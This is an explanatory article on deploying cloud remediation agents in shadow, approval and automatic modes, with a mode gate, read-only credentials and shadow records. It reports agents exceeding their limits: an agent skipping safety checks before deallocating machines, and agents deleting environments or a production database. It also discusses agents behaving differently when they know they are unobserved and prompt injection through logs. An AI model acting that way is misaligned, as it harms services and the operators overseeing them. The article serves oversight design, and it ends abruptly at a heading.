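# Shadow-First Deployment of Automated Remediation Agents on Cloud Services

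## What is a remediation agent, and what do its three modes allow?

A remediation agent is software that monitors a cloud service, works out what has gone wrong, and selects a change meant to repair it. The change may be as small as restarting one program or as large as withdrawing a new release from every data centre. Some agents follow fixed rules, some use a model trained on past faults, and many recent ones rely on a large language model. Shadow-first deployment introduces such an agent in three stages. The agent at first only records the repairs it would make, later makes them when an engineer approves, and eventually makes some of them without approval.

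The engineer, or operator, is the person responsible for the service, who would otherwise make the repair by hand. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from site reliability engineering (SRE), Google's name for this work.

### From signal to repair

Operators and agents can't observe a large cloud service directly, so they work from telemetry, the data that the service emits about itself. Metrics are numbers sampled over time, such as memory use or the share of requests that fail. Logs are the text records that programs write as they run. A trace follows a single request through the microservices, the small programs that each handle part of it. Investigators also check the list of recent changes, since problems often start with a new release. This evidence is always incomplete, and better reasoning can't recover a measurement that was never taken. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service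 Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in running online services, points out that sampling drops some of the evidence, clocks on different machines disagree, and some data arrives only after a decision has had to be made.

Engineers also distinguish bad behaviour from merely unusual behaviour with a service-level indicator, a measured quantity that matters to users, and a service-level objective (SLO), the target for that quantity. For example, the indicator might be the share of requests answered within 300 milliseconds and the objective 99.9% over 30 days, which allows one request in a thousand to take longer or fail. Monitoring software sends an alert when an indicator crosses a set limit. Malesevic and Heiser, in *AI in SRE*, a post on Google's cloud blog, call this a core practice of the profession. They add that one fixed limit works poorly when customers use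 a product in very different ways, so Google also raises alerts when a service departs from its usual behaviour. Zhao and colleagues define an incident as a period when the service breaks an objective or credibly threatens to.

The paper's running example is a payment service whose new release keeps objects in a cache with no size limit. As memory fills, the program pauses more and more often to free some, which slows payments. The checkout service then retries its slow calls, which adds traffic and slows payments further until the payment service misses its objective. The operator gets an alert about slowness, which is several steps removed from the cause. Restarting the program empties the memory and lowers response times for a while, but the fault remains. Rolling back the release removes the cause, but the incident lasts until response times and the queues behind the service are acceptable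 again.

An agent gets from the alert to the rollback by following a loop known as MAPE-K in autonomic computing, the study of systems that manage themselves. The name stands for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with a shared store of knowledge. *Autonomic Microservice Management via Agentic AI and MAPE-K Integration* (Esposito, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2025) fits language-model agents into this loop. Monitoring collects the data, and analysis identifies the anomaly. Planning turns that anomaly into a list of actions that a machine can run, with an estimate of their risk. Execution then changes the service.

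MAPE-K has no separate verification step because the next round of monitoring is supposed to cover it, but a separate step helps with repairs. When the platform replies that it has restarted a program, the reply confirms only the restart, and Zhao and colleagues insist that such a reply does not show recovery. The agent therefore has to check a postcondition, a measurable state that must hold after the action, such as response time staying within the objective for ten minutes. If the postcondition fails, the agent can restore the earlier state or call a person.

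The agent can also repeat earlier steps in its loop before it acts, unlike older monitoring software, which ran every incident through the same fixed pipeline. For example, an agent that finds slow payments can ask for traces. If several causes still fit, it can check the latest release, or stop and hand the incident over if the evidence can't distinguish between them.

### The three modes

Whenever the loop ends in a repair, the agent produces a proposed action, which is a structured record of the operation, its target, its parameters, the evidence for it and the result it expects. The agent's mode determines what happens to that record.

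| | Shadow mode | Acknowledgement mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent computes | A diagnosis and a proposed action | The same | The same |
| The system executes | Nothing that the agent proposes; the operator makes the repair | The proposed action, once an operator approves it | Any proposed action within the agent's limits |
| Who decides on the repair | The operator, independently of the agent | The operator, on the agent's proposal | The agent, within limits that operators set beforehand |
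| The log holds | The proposed action and its evidence, to set beside what the operator did | The proposal, the operator's verdict and, after approval, the outcome | The proposal, its execution and the outcome |
| A wrong answer costs | The time of whoever reviews the log | The operator's time if the operator catches it; harm to the service if not | Harm to the service until a check or a person reverses it |

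Suppose the agent concludes that the payment release must be rolled back. In shadow mode, it records that conclusion but doesn't show it to the operator, who may well try a restart first. In acknowledgement mode, it shows the operator the same record and asks for a verdict. Google Cloud gives an example from a simulated incident, in which an agent proposes running a restart script and the engineer reads the plan and types "SGTM, execute the restart" (SGTM means "sounds good to me"). In automatic mode, the agent rolls the release back immediately and the operator reads about it afterwards.

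Restrictions that limit the harm from a wrong diagnosis also limit the benefit of a correct one. In shadow mode, a correct diagnosis doesn't help users, because the outage still lasts as long as the operator needs to fix it. In acknowledgement mode, it has no effect until someone reads it.

The table's first row is the same in every column, and a formula in Zhao and colleagues' survey expresses this more exactly. They model the agent's next step, *d*, as a draw from a policy: *d* ~ π(*B*, *O*, *G*, *K*, *T*, *P*). Here *B* stands for the causes still under consideration, *O* for everything observed so far, *G* for the map of dependencies between components, *K* for operational knowledge, *T* for the available tools and *P* for the rules and permissions in force. The step may be a query, a test, an action, a call for help or a decision to stop. Any action must belong to a set *A* of actions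 that need no new human decision.

Each mode is a setting of *A*. In shadow mode, *A* contains no changes to the service, and the agent has no way to get one approved. In acknowledgement mode, *A* also contains no changes, but an operator can approve individual actions. In automatic mode, *A* contains the kinds of action that the operators have approved in advance.

However, *P* is an input to π, so an agent that can read its own mode might choose differently in each mode, and its record in shadow mode would then be a poor guide to its behaviour in the others. The three modes are settings of the same agent only if the setting is kept outside it, in a mode gate that logs, holds or passes each proposed action. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, likewise treats autonomy as a configurable parameter of the software around the model, which an organisation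 can adjust for each task and tool. The modes also have identical inputs only until the first repair, because after that the agent in shadow mode observes a service that somebody else has changed.

A case in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) shows that the choice of mode has little to do with what an agent can do. The agent finds gaps in a data platform's data and can start backfill jobs to fill them. A careless backfill can corrupt data that other systems read, so a supervisor watches the results and approves consequential actions. The same agent could also work purely as an adviser, with people carrying out every repair. The organisation would refuse to let it run unsupervised, whatever its technical capabilities.

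Operators can set an agent's mode separately for each action class, meaning a kind of action on a kind of target. For example, an agent might restart single programs without approval, ask before it rolls back a release, and only log what it would do to a database. Esposito and colleagues propose a similar scheme, in which the agent carries out low- and medium-risk actions directly, while high-risk ones count towards a threshold at which it must stop and alert a person. Sorting actions by risk can be difficult, and their sample list puts bringing a service back under both medium and high risk.

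### Acknowledging, approving and having permission

In acknowledgement mode, the operator approves one specific action, and the executor, the component with permission to change the service, carries it out. "Acknowledge" has a weaker meaning in paging software, where an engineer who acknowledges an alert only confirms having seen it. This normally stops the software from calling the next person on the rota, but it doesn't change the service or commit the engineer to a particular repair. The same engineer can acknowledge the page and then reject the agent's proposal.

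An agent's mode, which determines whether it must ask before acting, is separate from its permissions, which determine whether it can access a resource at all. According to Microsoft's documentation for its Azure SRE Agent, the agent can act only if both its mode and its permissions allow it. For example, suppose a web application is slow because it is short of memory, and the agent has permission to restart it. In review mode, the agent proposes the restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime and waits for approval. In autonomous mode, it restarts the application and reports afterwards. Without that permission, even an agent in autonomous mode must ask a user for temporary access.

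The reverse combination, an agent with wide permissions running in acknowledgement mode, is more dangerous because only the gate can stop a wrong plan from reaching the service, and a mistake in the gate can do as much damage as the permissions allow. In *AI in SRE*, the white paper behind Google's blog post, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues therefore want agents to have their own identities, separate from their developers', and to receive access only on demand and only as much as the task needs.

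### Two older ideas behind the modes

Shadow mode comes from software testing. Before Facebook (2008) released its chat feature to 70 million people almost overnight, it ran what it called a dark launch. Facebook pages connected to the chat servers, queried them for which friends were online and simulated sending messages, all invisibly to users. The engineers could fix the bugs that appeared under this load before anyone depended on the feature.

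Shadow mode more closely resembles traffic teeing, which Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its handbook on reliability, describes as copying live requests to a second version of a system. Users receive only the production version's answers, and engineers discard the new version's answers or compare them with the real ones. An agent in shadow mode works similarly, but it receives telemetry instead of requests and proposes repairs instead of answers. The comparison is limited because a repair changes the service, so operators see the effect of only one repair at a time, whereas two versions of a web page can both answer the same request. Even with ordinary requests, the two versions can interfere with each other. According to the chapter, if they share a cache, the copied traffic makes the cache look more effective than it is.

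The other two modes come from research on human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out ten levels of sharing work between a person and a computer in the remote control of underwater vehicles. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated the scale. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, which is acknowledgement mode. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer goes ahead. At level 7 the computer acts without offering a veto and informs the person afterwards, and by level 10 it acts without involving the person at all. Automatic mode covers level 7 and above, and also includes actions with a veto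 window, because they go ahead without consent if the operator is asleep.

The 2000 paper also split a task into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it, and argued that designers can automate each to a different degree. A remediation agent acquires and analyses information by itself in every mode. The modes differ in how a selected action becomes a change.

Current scales for operations software follow the same pattern, but their level numbers do not match. On Google's scale, an L1 agent investigates, and a person approves and carries out the repair. At L2 the agent carries out the repair after approval, at L3 it needs no approval for well-defined cases, and at L4 it manages whole incidents. On Zhao and colleagues' scale, an L2 system may only read data, an L3 system may take approved actions, and an L4 system may carry out reversible actions that people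 have approved in advance. An "L2 agent" may therefore be able to restart a production server or only read data, depending on the scale.

None of these scales has a level for shadow mode. They rank how much help a person receives or how much authority a person gives up, but an agent in shadow mode can do all the analysis of a fully automatic one while giving the operator no help. Zhao and colleagues mention shadow workflows, but list them as a kind of evidence for a system, separately from its levels of authority.

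## Why not let the agent act from the first day?

Staging prolongs some outages the agent could have ended sooner. Organisations accept this because a wrong repair can do more damage than the original fault, and nobody knows at launch how often a new agent will choose a wrong one. Papapanagiotou and colleagues add that an agent can change more of a service than a person can, and do so faster, so its mistakes spread further before anyone stops them.

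### How repairs enlarge incidents

A wrong repair is riskier than a wrong diagnosis because it changes the service rather than just wasting an operator's time. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of such agents, describes the failure as a "wrong change at the wrong time". Even routine repairs can fail this way. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that restarting a program that holds data in memory can corrupt work in progress, and that rolling back a healthy copy of a service can remove capacity just as demand rises. Google's engineers give the example of draining a cell, which means removing a group of servers from the load balancer so that its traffic goes elsewhere. This is usually low-risk but can be high-risk during a regional peak.

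A correct diagnosis doesn't make an action safe. Dai and colleagues compare restarting a database with clearing a cache. Both might have a 70% chance of fixing a given fault, but they score the restart at 0.70 for blast radius and 0.25 for reversibility, and clearing the cache at 0.10 and 0.98.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested several agents on 90 failure scenarios in running test systems. The agents had to diagnose each failure and then fix it. When the diagnosis was correct, the repair worked 68% to 89% of the time, depending on the agent and the conditions. When the diagnosis was wrong, the repair still worked 22% to 62% of the time, sometimes because the agent recognised a familiar symptom and sometimes because it kept trying. One agent averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.9 after a correct one. A failed attempt in a test system only wastes time,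 but each attempt on a live service is another change that may affect users.

Automation can also make one mistake everywhere at once. Amazon Web Services' (AWS) *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an example from October 2025 in a database that many other AWS products depend on. One of the programs that update the database's network addresses was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, but a second program installed an even newer list before the slow program finished. The slow program then overwrote the new list with its old one, which the second program deleted as out of date. This immediately removed every address for the database's main entry point in the Northern Virginia region. Customers had trouble connecting for almost three hours, and engineers had to repair the records because the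 automation could not.

Later that morning, an automated repair made the incident worse. AWS's load balancers run health checks and remove machines that fail them. New servers were entering service before their network settings had reached them, so some healthy machines alternately failed and passed the checks. The extra work slowed the health-check system and triggered an automatic failover, which took working capacity out of service. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52, but connection errors continued until engineers switched the failover off at 9:36. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover.

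These programs were conventional automation, not language-model agents. Staging might not have prevented either failure, because both required an unusual combination of events that a shadow period could easily have missed. The incident is at least as good an argument for limiting how much any automation can change at once.

### Two cases involving AI agents

Microsoft reports that its own Azure SRE Agent once took a wrong action that its permissions allowed. The agent was supposed to complete five safety checks before deallocating virtual machines, which means shutting them down and releasing their hardware. In one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent should have stopped and called a person, but it matched the situation to a remembered case in which deallocation had been safe, and went ahead. No approval step intercepted the command. Microsoft doesn't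 report any damage to customers. A permission check alone couldn't have prevented the mistake, but an operator who saw that two of the five checks were missing could have refused the command.

The other case is disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS had suffered a 13-hour interruption the previous December after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. According to Engadget's summary, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, four people familiar with the matter said the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder quotes a senior AWS employee from the same Financial Times article, who said there had been at least two production outages and that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue by itself.

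Amazon blames user error, a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon calls the claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. It also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the employee involved had broader permissions than expected. TechTarget notes in *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted an environment.

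In March, Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone had deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it.

Kiro is a coding agent rather than a remediation agent, and the public evidence doesn't settle whether its judgement or the engineer's access was more to blame. This matters less for staging than it might seem. According to Amazon, a tool that normally requests approval before acting was running with more access than intended. One of the company's remedies was to require peer review for production access, which adds a second person before a change, whether a human or an agent proposes it.

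### The unknown error rate

An organisation could reasonably skip the early stages if it knew its agent was almost never wrong, but at launch it has only test results. Dai and colleagues tested several methods on a 41-service train-booking application with deliberately injected faults. Repairs chosen by a language model acting without a safety check failed or made things worse in 21.4% of cases. Repairs taken from a runbook, which lists a standard repair for each kind of fault, did so in 18.3%. These figures include repairs that didn't work but did no harm, so the share that did harm must be lower.

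Such figures also don't carry over to a real service, because an agent's error rate depends heavily on which faults occur. Clark and colleagues took 34 of their scenarios from older benchmarks and built 13 around new kinds of failure, including hardware faults and several faults at once. They counted a run as a full success if both the diagnosis and the repair were correct. One agent's success rate fell from 63.7% on the older scenarios to 17.9% on the new ones, and those of two others fell from 60.8% to 28.2% and from 57.8% to 15.4%. In one new scenario, a disk intermittently returned read errors. The agents blamed the application's error handling, and none proposed checking the disk.

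Models newer than those tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, will probably score higher, but a service's next fault may still be unlike anything in a benchmark. Zhao and colleagues warn that people may mistake offline accuracy or success in a sandbox for evidence that an agent can run a production service alone.

Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer who helps keep Anthropic's Claude models online, has found a more specific weakness on a live service. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at the QCon London conference, Palcuie called Claude superhuman at gathering evidence but unreliable at telling causes from correlations. The main example is the loss of a cache of intermediate results, which forces servers to redo a great deal of work because they must reprocess a whole conversation for every new word. On Palcuie's graphs, requests roughly double when errors appear. Each time,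 Claude blamed a rise in traffic and recommended more servers, when the engineers needed to find out why the cache had failed.

Palcuie corrected this mistake six or seven times. Adding a note to Claude's standing instructions fixed this case, but Claude still confused correlation with causation in others. In a New Year's Eve incident from the same talk, Claude did better than an engineer would have. Investigating a burst of server errors, it noticed that about 200 accounts were each sending exactly 22 images, traced them to a batch of some 4,000 accounts created in the same period, and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie would have filed a software bug. An agent with such uneven abilities can easily earn trust by investigating well and then lose it by making a bad repair.

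### When approval is worth the wait

A simple model shows how the error rate affects the choice between acknowledgement and automatic mode. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real service. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is harmful and *H* the outage minutes that a harmful action adds. Let *q* be the share of harmful proposals that a reviewer catches and *d* the delay in minutes that approval adds to each incident.

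Without approval, harmful actions add *pH* minutes to the average incident. With approval, every incident lasts *d* minutes longer, but only the harmful actions that the reviewer misses go ahead, so the total added is *d* + *p*(1 − *q*)*H*. Approval shortens outages overall when the second figure is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

*p* · *q* · *H* > *d*.

Suppose a harmful action adds 300 minutes (*H*) to an incident and approval takes 12 (*d*). Over 100 incidents, approval adds 1,200 minutes of waiting, as much as four harmful actions would. A reviewer who catches every harmful proposal therefore saves time overall if more than 4% of proposals are harmful. If the reviewer catches only half of them (*q* = 0.5), the threshold rises to 8%. The table gives the threshold, *d*/(*qH*), for these and three other invented cases.

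| Case | *H* (minutes) | *d* (minutes) | *q* | Approval pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer catches every harmful action | 300 | 12 | 1 | 4% |
| Reviewer catches half | 300 | 12 | 0.5 | 8% |
| Reviewer catches half and must first wake up | 300 | 45 | 0.5 | 30% |
| Restart that is easy to reverse | 15 | 12 | 1 | 80% |
| Deletion that takes 30 hours to recover from | 1,800 | 12 | 0.5 | 1.3% |

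The thresholds differ so much that one rule for all of an agent's actions makes little sense. Approval is hardly ever worth the delay for the easily reversed restart, but it is worth it for the deletion, even if the agent is right 98% of the time. The test results above don't show whether approval is worthwhile in the cases in between. If a quarter of the language model's failed repairs in Dai and colleagues' test had been harmful, *p* would have been about 5%. At that rate, approval would be worth the delay if the reviewer caught every harmful repair, but not if the reviewer caught only half of them.

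The formula also needs a value for *p*, which an organisation doesn't have at launch. This is the main argument for starting in shadow mode, where operators can begin to estimate how often the agent is wrong without suffering the consequences of its mistakes.

The model counts all minutes equally, although a repair that takes down a whole service does more harm per minute than a delay in fixing one slow page. Because it counts only minutes, it also leaves out permanent losses such as deleted data. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* describes a case from April 2026 in which, according to the founder of the car-rental software firm PocketOS, a coding agent deleted the production database in nine seconds. Systems were offline for more than 30 hours, and the firm had no usable backup.

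Mistakes also aren't independent, which creates a risk that averages don't capture. An agent that misreads one kind of graph will probably misread it in every similar incident, perhaps on several services at once. The value of *q* isn't fixed either. Reviewers may miss the harmful proposals that look most plausible, and may check less carefully once approving becomes a habit. They can also reject good proposals, which prolongs outages further. The model also leaves out the operator's time, which is central to the case against approval.

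### The case against waiting

The wait for a person is longest at night. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning at Amazon's Kiro team. An agent that could read the team's systems but not change them posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. Somarouthu notes that a human investigation wouldn't have started at that hour. The engineer on call still had to decide what to do next. Even short delays matter to Google, which gives its agents only about two minutes to add context to an alert before a person sees it.

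Sometimes acting is also the quickest way to learn. Palcuie distrusts Claude's explanations, but still recommends that teams with easy rollbacks revert a suspect release and see whether the errors stop.

Microsoft's engineers argue that if every meaningful action needs approval, the human is still running the system "one click at a time". For now, they still require approval for every change, while letting the agent read freely and having the system block deletions. They consider this safe but too blunt, because it treats all changes alike.

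Operations teams' workload makes this objection more pressing. TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* (2026) argues that human approval doesn't scale, partly because AI-written code already gives these teams more defects than they can handle. The article includes a May 2026 survey of 330 IT professionals about using AI to manage networks. About 60% used recommendations with automation that a person triggers, and 28.5% allowed autonomous actions, up from roughly 20% in earlier surveys. When asked about the biggest barrier to autonomous action, 59.7% chose trust or the time needed to validate the technology. The survey doesn't show whether organisations that allowed autonomous action had fewer or shorter outages.

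Consulting people more often doesn't necessarily make repairs much safer either. In Dai and colleagues' test, which decisions reached a person mattered more than how many did. One method passed 49.5% of its decisions to a person and still had a false-repair rate of 13.8%. Their own method, which weighs the risk of each action and how busy the operators are, passed on 36.5% and had a false-repair rate of 11.2%.

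Palcuie worries that operators who only approve an agent's repairs will eventually lose the skill to handle the incidents it can't fix. Papapanagiotou and colleagues, by contrast, consider it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that can't scale, and want engineers to design the limits within which agents work. Shadow mode postpones any loss of skill because operators still make every repair themselves.

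These objections are strongest against requiring approval for every action indefinitely, and much weaker against a period of observation followed by different rules for different actions. Google already applies such rules to its AI Operator, an agent that is the first to respond to production alerts. It needs a person's approval for critical operations but repairs minor incidents by itself.

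## How can an agent work out a fix without carrying it out?

Developers usually divide the agent into two programs, one that works out repairs and one that makes them, with a check between the two. In a hypothetical incident, a web service runs as six identical copies, or instances, that share the incoming requests. Five use about 60% of their memory. Memory use on the sixth, web-4, has risen from 82% to 94% in 24 minutes, and at that rate it will run out in another 12. The agent concludes that web-4 needs a restart.

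### Planner, mode gate and executor

The planner reads telemetry, forms a diagnosis and selects a repair. Only the executor has permission to change the service. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* describes the same division in terms of authority, where a system may have the right to draft a change but not to apply it.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system for Microsoft Azure's network that separates planning from execution. A planning agent writes a structured plan, including criteria for success and conditions for aborting. A separate execution agent then locks the affected devices, records their current state and applies the steps. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the work further. Its coordinating model, the Observer, never interacts with the service directly. It sends queries to a read-only Probe and changes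 to an Executor that accepts only commands on an approved list.

Dividing the agent doesn't seem to make it less capable. On AIOpsLab, a benchmark of 86 operations tasks, Yang and colleagues' system solved 66.3% of the tasks in at least one of five attempts, compared with 41.9% for the previous best system. They attribute the improvement to separating reading from writing, but their system also condenses long outputs and keeps summaries of earlier steps, so the comparison doesn't show which feature helped.

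The planner outputs a proposed action with typed fields, each of which accepts only one kind of value. The target field accepts only the name of an existing instance, and the operation field accepts only an entry from a fixed list. A sentence such as "restart the server with the memory problem" would leave the executor to guess which server. Malik's system also attaches a contract to every operation, which lists its inputs, outputs, possible errors and necessary permissions, and states whether running it twice has the same result as running it once. This last detail matters for web-4 because a second restart would interrupt it again.

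*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) focuses on the check between planner and executor. The design converts every proposal to a standard form with seven fields: the actor, the target system, the operation, the resource, the parameters, the blast radius and the context. Requests that differ only in wording, such as "prod" and "production", become identical. The check then returns permit, defer or deny, and the executor acts only on a permit. Fatmi leaves the agent's reasoning out of the standard form because it varies from run to run. A shadow record should still store that reasoning with the action, since reviewers will want to know why the agent chose that action.

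The gate can also test parts of the reasoning. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) treats each statement in an agent's explanation as a claim that software outside the planner can accept, reject or mark as unresolved, so the check doesn't rely on the component that wrote the proposal. If the planner's reason for the restart is that the other five instances are healthy, the gate can query them itself.

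In the following pseudocode, one planner serves all three modes.

```
PLANNER  (read-only credentials; cannot see the mode)
every minute:
    evidence  = read telemetry
    diagnosis = diagnose(evidence)
    if diagnosis calls for a repair:
        send proposed action to mode gate
    else:
        log "no action"

MODE GATE  (separate program with its own settings)
on receiving an action:
    reply "received"
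    if the action repeats an open record:
        add the repeat to that record; stop
    mode = setting for this action class
    open a record of the action and the mode
    if a field or precondition is invalid:
        log the reason; stop
    if mode is "automatic"
       or (mode is "acknowledgement" and operator approves):
        send action to executor

EXECUTOR  (the only part with write credentials)
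on receiving an action from the gate:
    carry it out
    check the postcondition; log the outcome
```

Only the gate has access to the mode setting, which is either shadow or live. It sends the planner the same reply every time, so the reply doesn't reveal whether the proposed action will be carried out. Keeping the reply vague is also useful because *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* warns that detailed reasons for a refusal can help a model bypass the check.

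The gate also fails safely. If someone misspells the mode or deletes the setting, neither condition for execution holds and the gate only logs the action. Fatmi's design likewise refuses an action when a policy is missing or the check times out. In Fatmi's tests on a single workstation, the check took a median of 2.24 milliseconds and less than 10 milliseconds in 95% of cases.

### Why read-only credentials are stronger than a flag

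A developer could build shadow mode more simply, with a flag in the agent's code that each tool checks before it changes anything. This protects the service only if every way of making a change includes the check. Someone may add a tool and forget the check, or the program may lose the setting when it restarts. A language model with access to a command line can make changes without using the tools. Zhao and colleagues add that telemetry can contain text that manipulates an agent's choice of tools. For example, an attacker could put an instruction in a web request so that the service writes it to a log that the agent reads.

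If the planner has read-only credentials, the platform rejects its request to restart web-4, whether the request came from a bug, a forgotten setting or an attacker's text. The team has to get one set of permissions right, rather than every path through the agent's code. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) similarly objects to giving agents cloud access keys, because that violates least privilege, the rule that a component should have only the access it needs. In its design, the models that judge proposed changes can't contact the service and instead work from a read-only copy of the service's state that trusted software fetches for them. The same restriction would hamper a planner, which has to choose each query based on the previous answer.

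Credentials can also protect the executor's side. Fatmi recommends issuing them only after a permit is granted, and only for the permitted action. In a test, none of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly without a permit succeeded. This result depends on the executor requiring permits, which the paper assumes real executors will do. Fatmi also reports that permits covered 99.93% of execution attempts in normal operation, and attributes the remaining 0.07% to faults and malformed requests introduced deliberately in the test.

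A team that wants only a shadow period can leave the executor without credentials, or not install it. Then even a serious mistake in the gate can't change the service. But nobody will discover faults in the executor until the agent moves to acknowledgement mode.

Read-only access still needs limits. A planner that can read stored passwords may find one that lets it make changes. A planner that can edit a code repository can also change the service if a pipeline automatically releases every edit.

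### Side effects that need their own rule

An agent that can't change the service can still affect the people and systems around it. Zhao and colleagues recommend that every tool declare its cost, its time limit and the kind of side effect it has, and that a broker between the agent and the platform enforce the limits. This suggests that in shadow mode the planner may write to the shadow log, but the gate should treat anything else that a person or another system would notice as a proposed action, to be logged and withheld.

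Tickets and messages fall under this rule. If the agent posts that web-4 is leaking memory, the operator may restart it because of that post, and the restart is no longer independent evidence that the agent was right. A ticket also creates work and may trigger other automation. The gate should therefore save the text of the ticket or message without sending it.

Queries are harder to handle, because the agent can't diagnose anything without them. A search through a month of logs can be expensive, and it can slow the monitoring system when operators need it most. The broker can cap the number of queries, the period they cover and how long they run. These caps should stay the same in later modes, since a planner with looser caps would get different evidence and might reach different conclusions.

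Even when an agent doesn't carry out a fix, what it stores in memory can affect how it handles later incidents. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes memory updates among the intermediate steps that can affect real outcomes. Suppose the planner proposes a restart, the operator fixes web-4 another way, and the planner then stores the note "restart proposed, memory recovered". In a later incident, it may retrieve this note as evidence that restarts work. The Microsoft agent that skipped two safety checks was also relying on a remembered case.

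Zhao and colleagues want an agent's memory to keep verified outcomes and expiry dates, because the agent can otherwise retrieve an old wrong diagnosis as support for a new one. In shadow mode, each entry should also record that the agent executed nothing and what the operator did. A team can instead freeze the memory for the whole shadow period, which keeps the agent constant during assessment but prevents it from learning from the incidents.

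### A complete shadow record

*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends keeping separate records of the diagnosis, the proposed change, the authorised execution and the verified recovery. The record for web-4 is divided the same way. The planner supplies the diagnosis and the proposed action, the gate adds its decision, and another program fills in the recovery after the incident.

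```
record
  id:               shadow-2041
  incident:         inc-778
  first_proposed:   1 December 2026, 14:05:00 UTC
  agent_version:    planner 3.2, model build 17, instructions 12

diagnosis
  finding:          memory leak on one instance, cause unknown
  confidence:       0.80
  alternative:      unusually large requests reaching only web-4
  evidence:
    web-4 memory:   82% at 13:41, 94% at 14:05
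    other five:     58% to 62%, steady
    changes:        none in the past 24 hours
    missing:        breakdown of memory use inside web-4

proposed_action
  operation:        restart_instance
  target:           web-4, run 9f3c
  parameters:       allow 30 seconds for open requests to finish
  action_class:     restart one stateless instance
  blast_radius:     1 of 6 instances, about 17% of capacity
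  precondition:     other five instances healthy
  expected_result:  memory below 70% and errors below 0.1%
                    for 10 minutes after the restart
  if_it_fails:      change nothing else; page the operator
  rollback:         none; nobody can undo a restart

gate
  mode:             shadow
  checks:           fields valid; precondition true at 14:05
  dry_run:          not attempted
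  decision:         log only
  simulated_wait:   until 14:16
  repeats:          9, the last at 14:14

execution
  by_agent:         none

recovery
  operator_action:  restarted web-4 at 14:14:30
  result:           memory 57% and errors below 0.1% at 14:25
  credited_to:      operator
```

The run number matters because it identifies the current run of web-4. If the instance had already restarted by itself, the proposal would concern a program that no longer exists. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running programs across many machines, similarly gives each stored object a version number and rejects a full update that cites an old one. The agent's version also matters, because changing the model or its instructions in effect creates a different agent, and reviewers shouldn't mix the two versions' results.

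The planner should also log the cycles in which it proposes nothing. An agent proposes no repairs when the service is healthy, but also when its telemetry feed has failed. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* recommends that monitoring distinguish an agent that is merely running from one that is successfully collecting evidence. Recording the age of the newest measurement in each "no action" entry is enough to tell the two cases apart. These entries also help reviewers find faults the agent missed.

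### When the fault doesn't go away

The fault on web-4 remains after the agent's first proposal, so the planner finds it again a minute later and proposes the same restart. By the time the operator acts, it has made ten proposals. If reviewers counted each one separately, this slow incident would carry more weight than nine quick incidents that produced one proposal each.

The gate therefore has to recognise repeats. Fatmi computes a hash of each action, a short code that is the same whenever the action's contents are the same. In one test, 64 parallel workers submitted a million copies of a single request, and the request never ran twice.

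In shadow mode, whether the gate recognizes a repeated proposal depends on what goes into the hash. If the hash includes the memory reading, 94% and 94.5% produce different hashes and every cycle looks like a new proposal. If it includes only the operation and the target, the gate will treat a restart of web-4 next month as a repeat of this one. Hashing the operation, target, parameters and incident number avoids both mistakes. The gate should also log each repeat, because the repeats show whether the agent kept proposing the same fix. If the planner switches from a restart to a rollback, the hash changes.

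Besides causing repeats, an unrepaired fault can mislead the agent. In automatic mode, the agent would have restarted web-4 at 14:05, allowed a minute for the restart and watched the postcondition for ten minutes. In shadow mode, nobody has restarted web-4, so the agent sees memory still rising at 14:06. It may wrongly conclude that the restart failed and propose something more drastic.

A simulated waiting period reduces this problem. The gate starts the same 11-minute wait that would follow a real restart, and files any new proposals for web-4 made during the wait under the original record. If the fault remains at 14:16, the gate opens a new record marked "not repaired" rather than "repair failed". Proposals for other instances still get their own records, because a leak on web-5 would be new information.

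The planner should treat a repair as complete only when telemetry confirms it, for example by showing a new run number for web-4. This rule works in every mode without revealing which one is in force. It also makes sense in automatic mode, where a command can fail without an error message.

### Plans with more than one step

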